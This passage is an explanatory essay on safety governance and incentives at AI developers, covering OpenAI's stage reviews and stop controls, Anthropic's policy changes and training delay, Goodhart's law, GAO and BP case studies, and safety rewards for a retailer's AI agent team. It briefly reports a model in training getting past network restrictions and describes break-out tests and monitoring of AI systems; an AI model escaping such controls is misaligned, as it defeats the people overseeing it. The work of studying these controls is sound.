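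Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that also covers those stages. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

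Some of OpenAI's rules also give people clear authority to stop work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and the tighter security has significantly delayed research. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a central control that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

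It is less clear who makes the final decision at OpenAI's stage reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but it does not say who usually makes them. Google DeepMind's plan has a similar weakness. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), it gives approval of a response plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and lists three councils as examples. This matters because an engineer with a concern two days before a launch needs to know which person to call.

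On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. These assessors should be harder to pressure than a specialist whose manager wants to launch, but their job is to assess and report, and OpenAI still decides whether to release.

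### Anthropic's pledge and its later delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain something close to a release gate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation.

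The many written steps in Anthropic's new policy (2026) include roadmaps with detailed safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case. Its section on misalignment sets out eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known faults in the models' behaviour is low, and then the argument's limitations. The roadmap goals have deadlines, which give safety work a place in the schedule but don't by themselves give anyone the power to hold back a model. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways round the models' safeguards that matched the combined efforts of outside participants in a reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline.

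Opinion on the change was divided. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have merit. A gate that everyone expects the company to ignore gives false reassurance, but a promise also makes going ahead more embarrassing, and Anthropic gave up some of that pressure.

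On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on the "costly delays". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

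A written step is therefore different from the power to stop. Until February, Anthropic had a written commitment to hold back dangerous models, but the company could rewrite it. An April update to the policy made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and in November the company voluntarily delayed a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

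A rule about when to pause is more useful to employees than leaving the decision to the company's discretion. In February, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report possible violations of the policy, but an employee who thinks the company should pause can't report a violation if the policy doesn't require a pause. She has to persuade the company's leaders, whose answer may depend on the competition. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

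OpenAI can revise its rules too. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before the company deployed a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development once a model reached "Critical". In August 2026, as its models approached or crossed such thresholds, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was applying tougher safeguards at the time, so a revision need not weaken the safety requirements. But each company sets the release conditions for models it wants to release.

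Amodei now wants the law to give some of that power to others. Mynavi News reports that he proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with authorities able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He would also require companies to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. A legal veto could be slow or badly judged. The proposal also covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would do little for the furniture retailer, where Ruth's veto will last only as long as the chief executive supports it.

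## Measuring and rewarding safety work without distorting it

The furniture retailer could make its performance reviews fairer to safety work by adding a safety metric. Suppose the head of product gives Hanna a third goal for the half-year, to halve the number of confirmed thefts, and offers her a $2,000 bonus for meeting it.

Hanna can reach this goal by making the agent harder to trick or by finding fewer thefts. The team learns of thefts from complaints and from the engineer who checks 50 random refunds and address changes each week. Suppose strangers commit 40 thefts in six months and the team finds 20. If the engineer stops chasing customers who don't answer the first call, the team may find only ten. Hanna would then get her bonus because the count has halved, even though customers lose as much as before.

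A more careful team could lose the bonus. Suppose it adds an identity check that cuts thefts from 40 to 30, and also improves its search so that it finds 80 per cent of them. Recorded thefts would rise from 20 to 24, even though fewer thefts took place.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

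Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. This is easy to confuse with the multitask problem, in which rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work. Hanna's theft goal could cause both problems. The team would record fewer of the thefts that occur, and it would have little reason to check whether the agent wrongly tells people they have no right to a refund.

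Metrics don't always go bad when they become targets, so "law" is too strong a word. The developers whose company told them to double their output could have split their work into tiny pieces, but they mostly didn't. How quickly a metric goes bad depends on whether people can improve the number with less effort than it takes to improve what it stands for, and on whether anyone would notice.

Test results can also mislead without anyone cheating. The retailer releases a version only if the agent gives in to no more than four of the 200 simulated thefts. An agent that gives in to 5 per cent of such tricks will fail ten on average, and has about a 2.6 per cent chance of passing by luck. But a team with a deadline will keep adjusting the agent's instructions and running the tests again. If it tries 20 versions that are no safer than the first, and their results are independent, the chance that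 at least one passes is 1 − 0.974^20, or about 41 per cent. The team may believe that its last adjustment worked. A colleague can check this by trying 200 new tricks on the version that passed, which will probably fail about ten.

People can also change how a risk is measured. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors started the run that destroyed it.

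### Bonuses for low injury rates

Factories paid people for good safety figures long before AI companies did. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the practice because OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide where to send inspectors. If bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries, OSHA may send inspectors to the wrong factories.

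GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of safety incentive scheme. A rate-based scheme rewards workers for a low rate of reported injuries, for example with $100 each after a year without any. A behaviour-based scheme rewards particular actions, such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. GAO estimated from a 2010 survey of factories that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones. Some had both. One factory gave its workers a lunch if no injury had led to lost working time, and a separate prize for the month's best safety suggestion.

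GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials. Several thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large. They expected more underreporting when a whole team loses its reward over one member's injury, because colleagues then have a reason to press the injured person not to report it.

The research gives this view limited support. GAO found only six studies of incentive schemes from the previous decade. Only two tested whether the schemes affected reporting, and neither found an effect. However, one of those two relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, which may be wrong. Only one of the six compared rate-based and behaviour-based schemes. It found fewer injuries with behaviour-based rewards and no effect from rate-based ones, but it measured injury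 rates, which can also fall when people stop reporting injuries. Some of the experts said the question is hard to settle because researchers have no access to workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it.

The theory gives good reason to expect under-reporting, but as of 2012 nobody had measured how much of it the bonuses caused. There was slightly better evidence on a related policy, drug testing after every reported accident. A study of a large retail chain found signs that these tests discouraged workers from reporting small injuries that were easy to hide. Such a test gives workers a personal reason not to report an injury, much as the risk of a bad review gives Hanna a reason not to delay a launch.

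GAO's survey also suggests that customers can add to the pressure. Some companies ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before they sign a contract. Among contract manufacturers that had received such requests, 38 per cent had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The difference doesn't prove that the requests led to the bonuses, because both may be more common in dangerous industries. Still, business customers who ask AI companies for incident counts should consider that they may be encouraging those companies to reward low counts.

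### BP's improving figures

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to form and fund an independent panel, which former U.S. Secretary of State James Baker chaired.

The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce, and sent engineers to compare written procedures with what people did. Its report distinguishes personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person at a time, from process safety, which covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar faults that can blow up part of a refinery.

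BP had considerably improved its personal injury rates and took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that this gave the company false confidence. Even if the injury rates were accurate, they were a poor measure of process safety, because the causes of a twisted ankle have little to do with the causes of an explosion.

BP also tracked some measures of process safety, but the panel thought that the company either didn't understand or didn't accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Staff combined figures from different refineries as they passed them up the company, so by the time the figures reached the head of the refining and marketing business, nobody could tell which refinery had the worst results. The panel believed that BP's system probably led people to under-report incidents and near misses. It also found that the company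 had not effectively held its executives and refinery managers accountable for process safety.

The panel showed that a large company could watch a safety metric closely for years and learn very little from it about its most serious danger. Its findings don't establish that injury bonuses or injury rates caused the explosion. The panel's terms of reference told it not to assign blame or look for root causes, and its members relied partly on their own experience in judging what they saw. They also found other weaknesses, including long overtime and so many head-office initiatives that staff were overloaded. The panel recommended, among other things, a mix of leading and lagging indicators for process safety and clearer accountability for managers at every level.

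### What carries over to AI

An AI company could easily repeat BP's mistake. Offensive answers are common and easy to see, so a laboratory that counts them can show improvement every month. If the count falls, executives may believe the model is getting safer in general, even though the training that made it politer may have done nothing to stop it from breaking into a computer network. A company with many products can also hide one agent's poor results in an average, as BP's reports hid the results of individual refineries.

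Rate-based rewards will probably cause similar trouble wherever the people who get the bonus also decide what counts as an incident, as Hanna's team does at the retailer.

AI companies have an advantage over factories in checking reports of harm, because an AI system can record every conversation and payment. A factory worker can hide a sprained wrist from her employer, and no researcher can look it up. With an AI system's records, someone outside the team can draw a random sample and compare it with what the team reported, so the employer depends much less on people's willingness to incriminate themselves. But a record helps only if the reader can recognise the harm in it. A phone call can easily confirm that a sofa delivery was redirected, while a conversation that slowly made someone more dependent on a chatbot may look harmless line by line.

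Engineers have known for decades that corroded pipes and faulty valves lead to explosions, so a refinery can reward inspections with some confidence that they matter. AI developers have far less experience of which tests predict serious harm. Their products also change within weeks, so a test worth rewarding now may be useless a few months later. An AI company should therefore be more hesitant than a refinery to attach large sums to any particular safety metric, and should replace the metric sooner.

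### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft is the main real example of a large AI company that changed its performance reviews to encourage this kind of work. Its scheme covers security, meaning protection against attackers, which is narrower than safety. A secure model can still flatter its users or misjudge a loan application.

In May 2024, after a series of intrusions, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior executives' pay on progress in security, GeekWire reports. In one of the intrusions, in 2023, hackers believed to be working from China got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations around the world. A US government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in April 2024 and said that all senior leaders should be accountable for the changes it wanted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" if they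 had to choose between it and something else, such as releasing a new feature.

On 5 August 2024, Microsoft's head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, extended the policy to performance reviews. Every employee would have a "Security Core Priority", with one part shared by everyone and an optional part specific to their role. Employees would set it at their next review and discuss their progress with their manager at later reviews, usually two or three times a year. Hogan said it was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". Priorities and reviews affect bonuses at Microsoft, but the company didn't tell GeekWire by how much. Tom Warren of *The Verge* reported that an internal question-and-answer document called an employee's effect on security a "key input" when managers recommend rewards.

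The scheme deals with one of Hanna's difficulties. A Microsoft engineer who had spent three days on a security flaw could mention it in her review, and her manager would have to ask. It is less clear what happened if those three days delayed a launch. Nadella had instructed employees to choose security, but a manager could praise her security work and still give the better rating to the colleague who shipped. Accountants and salespeople also had to set a security priority, and many probably had little to write beyond completing their training.

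Reports conflict on whether the scheme survives in its original form. Microsoft removed the companywide core priorities on security and diversity from its reviews in late 2025, according to a story from *The Verge* reposted by Digitpatrox. TelecomLive's *Microsoft quietly make big changes to its employee performance reviews* adds that employees no longer had to answer set questions about their contribution to either. But People Matters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a new system in which employees set fewer goals, based on outcomes, and security is the only required priority. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft dropped the separate question but still expects one of the new goals to concern security. That might be an improvement, since an engineer would have to name a result instead of describing her intentions.

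Microsoft has published little that shows whether the scheme worked. The *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists the new reviews among improvements in culture and states that engineering teams had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the most urgent security tasks. That figure measures only effort, and most of the work must have begun before anyone had a review under the new rules. The *Annual Report 2025* (2025) claims "significant progress" on security but does not separate the effect of the reviews from that of the engineers, the training or the new security officers in each product group.

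Microsoft disclosed in its autumn 2024 proxy statement that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of his responsibility for security. The board cut it roughly in half, to $5.2 million, but his total pay still rose by 63 per cent to about $79 million, mostly because of share awards. A safety condition on one part of an executive's pay may have symbolic value, but it won't change much if the rest depends on growth.

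### Seven designs compared

A company that wants to reward safety work has several designs to choose from, and can combine them:

| Design | What it rewards | How people can game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety goal in every review | Having a safety contribution to describe | Choose an easy goal and describe it well | Microsoft used it but has published no test of its effect |
| Credit for problems found | Searching and speaking up | Report trivial problems, or save real ones for later | One of three studies in GAO's review that looked at such rewards separately found fewer injuries |
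| Executive pay tied to safety | Whatever the board counts as progress | Agree easy targets, or press staff for good figures | Microsoft used it, with no measured effect on security |
| Minimum condition before any bonus | Reaching the minimum | Hide a failure that would cost the whole bonus | Kerr's insurer, where staff turned up for work to keep their raise |
| Shared team measure | Helping colleagues | Leave the work to others, or press them to keep quiet | Experts' warnings in GAO's review |
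| Weaker rewards for launches | Nothing in particular, but safety work costs less | Little to game, though some people may work less | Holmström and Milgrom's theory, and comparisons between firms |
| Protection for those who report | Nothing, but it removes a penalty | Managers can retaliate in ways that are hard to prove | Three of four studies in GAO's review linked a good safety culture to more reporting |

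None of this evidence comes from an experiment on AI developers, so a company that adopts one of these designs is making an informed guess.

Crediting people for the problems they find has the most direct appeal, because it reverses the usual incentive to keep quiet. OSHA prefers it to rewarding low injury rates. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reports that the agency suggests rewarding workers who identify hazards or help investigate near misses. Its examples are small, such as a T-shirt for serving on a safety committee or a modest prize for a good suggestion. Small rewards make sense here. If the retailer paid Hanna $500 for every weakness she found in the agent, she could earn more by splitting one weakness into five reports, or by leaving a flaw in her own code and discovering it after launch. She would have less reason to do either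 if the reward were a line in her review crediting her, written by someone who had judged how serious the problem was.

Making a bonus depend on a minimum safety condition gives people a strong reason to meet it, but can also give them a reason to hide problems. Suppose Hanna can earn $10,000 for meeting her ordinary goals, but only if no customer loses a sofa to a thief. Reporting the first theft she hears about would then cost her $10,000. If the condition is instead that the team has run its tests, followed up its weekly sample and kept the records, reporting a theft costs her nothing, and a colleague can check in an hour whether the team did the work. This condition works like the required 14 hours of safety work in the earlier example.

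Even when nobody hides anything, a shared measure weakens each person's incentive to do safety work. If all eight members of the team split a bonus for good safety work equally, an engineer whose extra effort raises the bonus by $800 receives only $100 of it. A shared measure may still help with tasks that need several people, and it avoids having to decide who prevented what.

Most of the other designs depend on protecting people who report problems, since few will take credit for bad news if they expect to suffer for it. But people who are allowed to object may still have little influence. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which assigning one group member to play devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't genuine or when the others saw it as part of the procedure. The paper also warns companies against treating safety culture as something they can install like an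 operating system. It argues that an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat certain kinds of concern as decisive, so that the person who raises one doesn't have to win the argument again each time.

### What the rules ask for

The closest thing to a rule on staff incentives is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act regards as posing a "systemic risk", so it covers frontier laboratories but not companies like the retailer.

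In Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of what would indicate one. For example, the company gives the staff who assess and reduce systemic risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Other indicators are that leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, that employees can challenge decisions about risk and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on what they report. The company also does not retaliate, including through negative evaluations, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

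That last point applies directly to performance reviews. The point about incentives is looser. It is one example among several, so a company could show a healthy culture in other ways, and it applies more clearly to people whose job is to deal with risk than to engineers who want to launch. The code doesn't say how much of anyone's pay should depend on safety, which is probably wise given how little evidence there is. But this leaves regulators with a hard judgement and makes it tempting for companies to simply produce a policy document. Deng and colleagues argue more generally that AI regulators should care more about substantive accountability than about compliance with procedures.

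California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers but does not regulate pay. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law would not protect an engineer who noticed a danger but whose job did not include dealing with such risks, although California's general whistleblower law might.

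Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are mainly about models and the safeguards around them. A laboratory can follow both sets of rules without publishing how safety work counts in performance ratings or bonuses, and an employee couldn't work out from either document how a week of safety testing would affect her next rating. A laboratory could publish these criteria with little downside, since it wouldn't have to reveal anyone's salary.

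### A small set for the retailer

The retailer has a hazard analysis, a set of tests, a weekly sample of refunds and a release gate run by Ruth, the head of fraud prevention. It still hasn't decided what happens to Hanna's rating when this work delays her launch. Four changes would be enough to start.

Hanna's manager first changes the launch goal. If Ruth holds a release because of a safety problem, the target date for refunds moves back by the number of days the problem takes to fix, so Hanna no longer loses her bonus over an identity check that takes a week. Ruth records the days and counts only those spent on the problem, because Hanna might be tempted to blame safety for ordinary delays. The manager also lets the closing rate miss its target by the amount the check lowered it in the trial. Hanna still has good reason to launch refunds and make them work well, but she no longer has to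 leave out the check to earn her bonus.

Next, the company sets a minimum condition for bonuses, covering the whole team and the head of product. The team must have run the simulated thefts on every release, followed up the weekly sample and recorded what it found. Someone from Ruth's department checks this twice a year by rerunning some tests and calling a few customers. The condition has to cover the head of product because she sets the closing-rate target that puts the others under pressure. If she could earn her full bonus while the team skipped its checks, she would have little reason to give the team time to do them.

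The third change is to give people credit for finding problems. When someone finds or fixes a serious weakness, Ruth writes a short note for their review, and the manager must consider it when she proposes a rating. A problem in a colleague's feature counts as much as one in the person's own, and ten trivial reports count no more than one. The note also gives the manager evidence from outside the team to show the other managers, who have never seen Hanna's work.

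Finally, the company protects people who report safety problems. If an engineer has raised a safety problem in the past six months and her manager proposes a lower rating than before, a manager from another department reviews the decision. The rule doesn't cover subtler retaliation, such as giving her dull work. But it covers the rating, which has the most effect on her pay, and the review takes less than an hour.

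The retailer should keep counting thefts but leave the count out of everyone's pay. Tying pay to it would tempt people to overlook thefts, and a bonus based on so few cases would mostly reward luck. The weekly samples add up to 1,300 refunds and address changes in half a year. If one in every 1,000 is a theft, the team will find 1.3 on average. It has about a 27 per cent chance of finding none and a 14 per cent chance of finding three or more, even if the agent hasn't changed. The count is still useful to Ruth, who can investigate how the agent allowed each theft.

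A safety goal in every review would add little for a team of eight whose work already includes safety steps, but it might help at headquarters, where people rarely think about the agent. The retailer also doesn't need a shared bonus for low theft figures, which would give team members a reason to silence a colleague who wanted to report theft.

These four changes can go wrong too. The team may run the required tests lazily, or Ruth may become friendly with Hanna and write generous notes. Once or twice a year, the retailer could pay an outsider to spend two days trying to rob it through the agent, and compare her findings with the team's reports. If she quickly finds serious weaknesses that nobody had written down, the retailer is rewarding the wrong work and should change the scheme. Her results shouldn't affect the bonus either, or the team will prepare for her visit.
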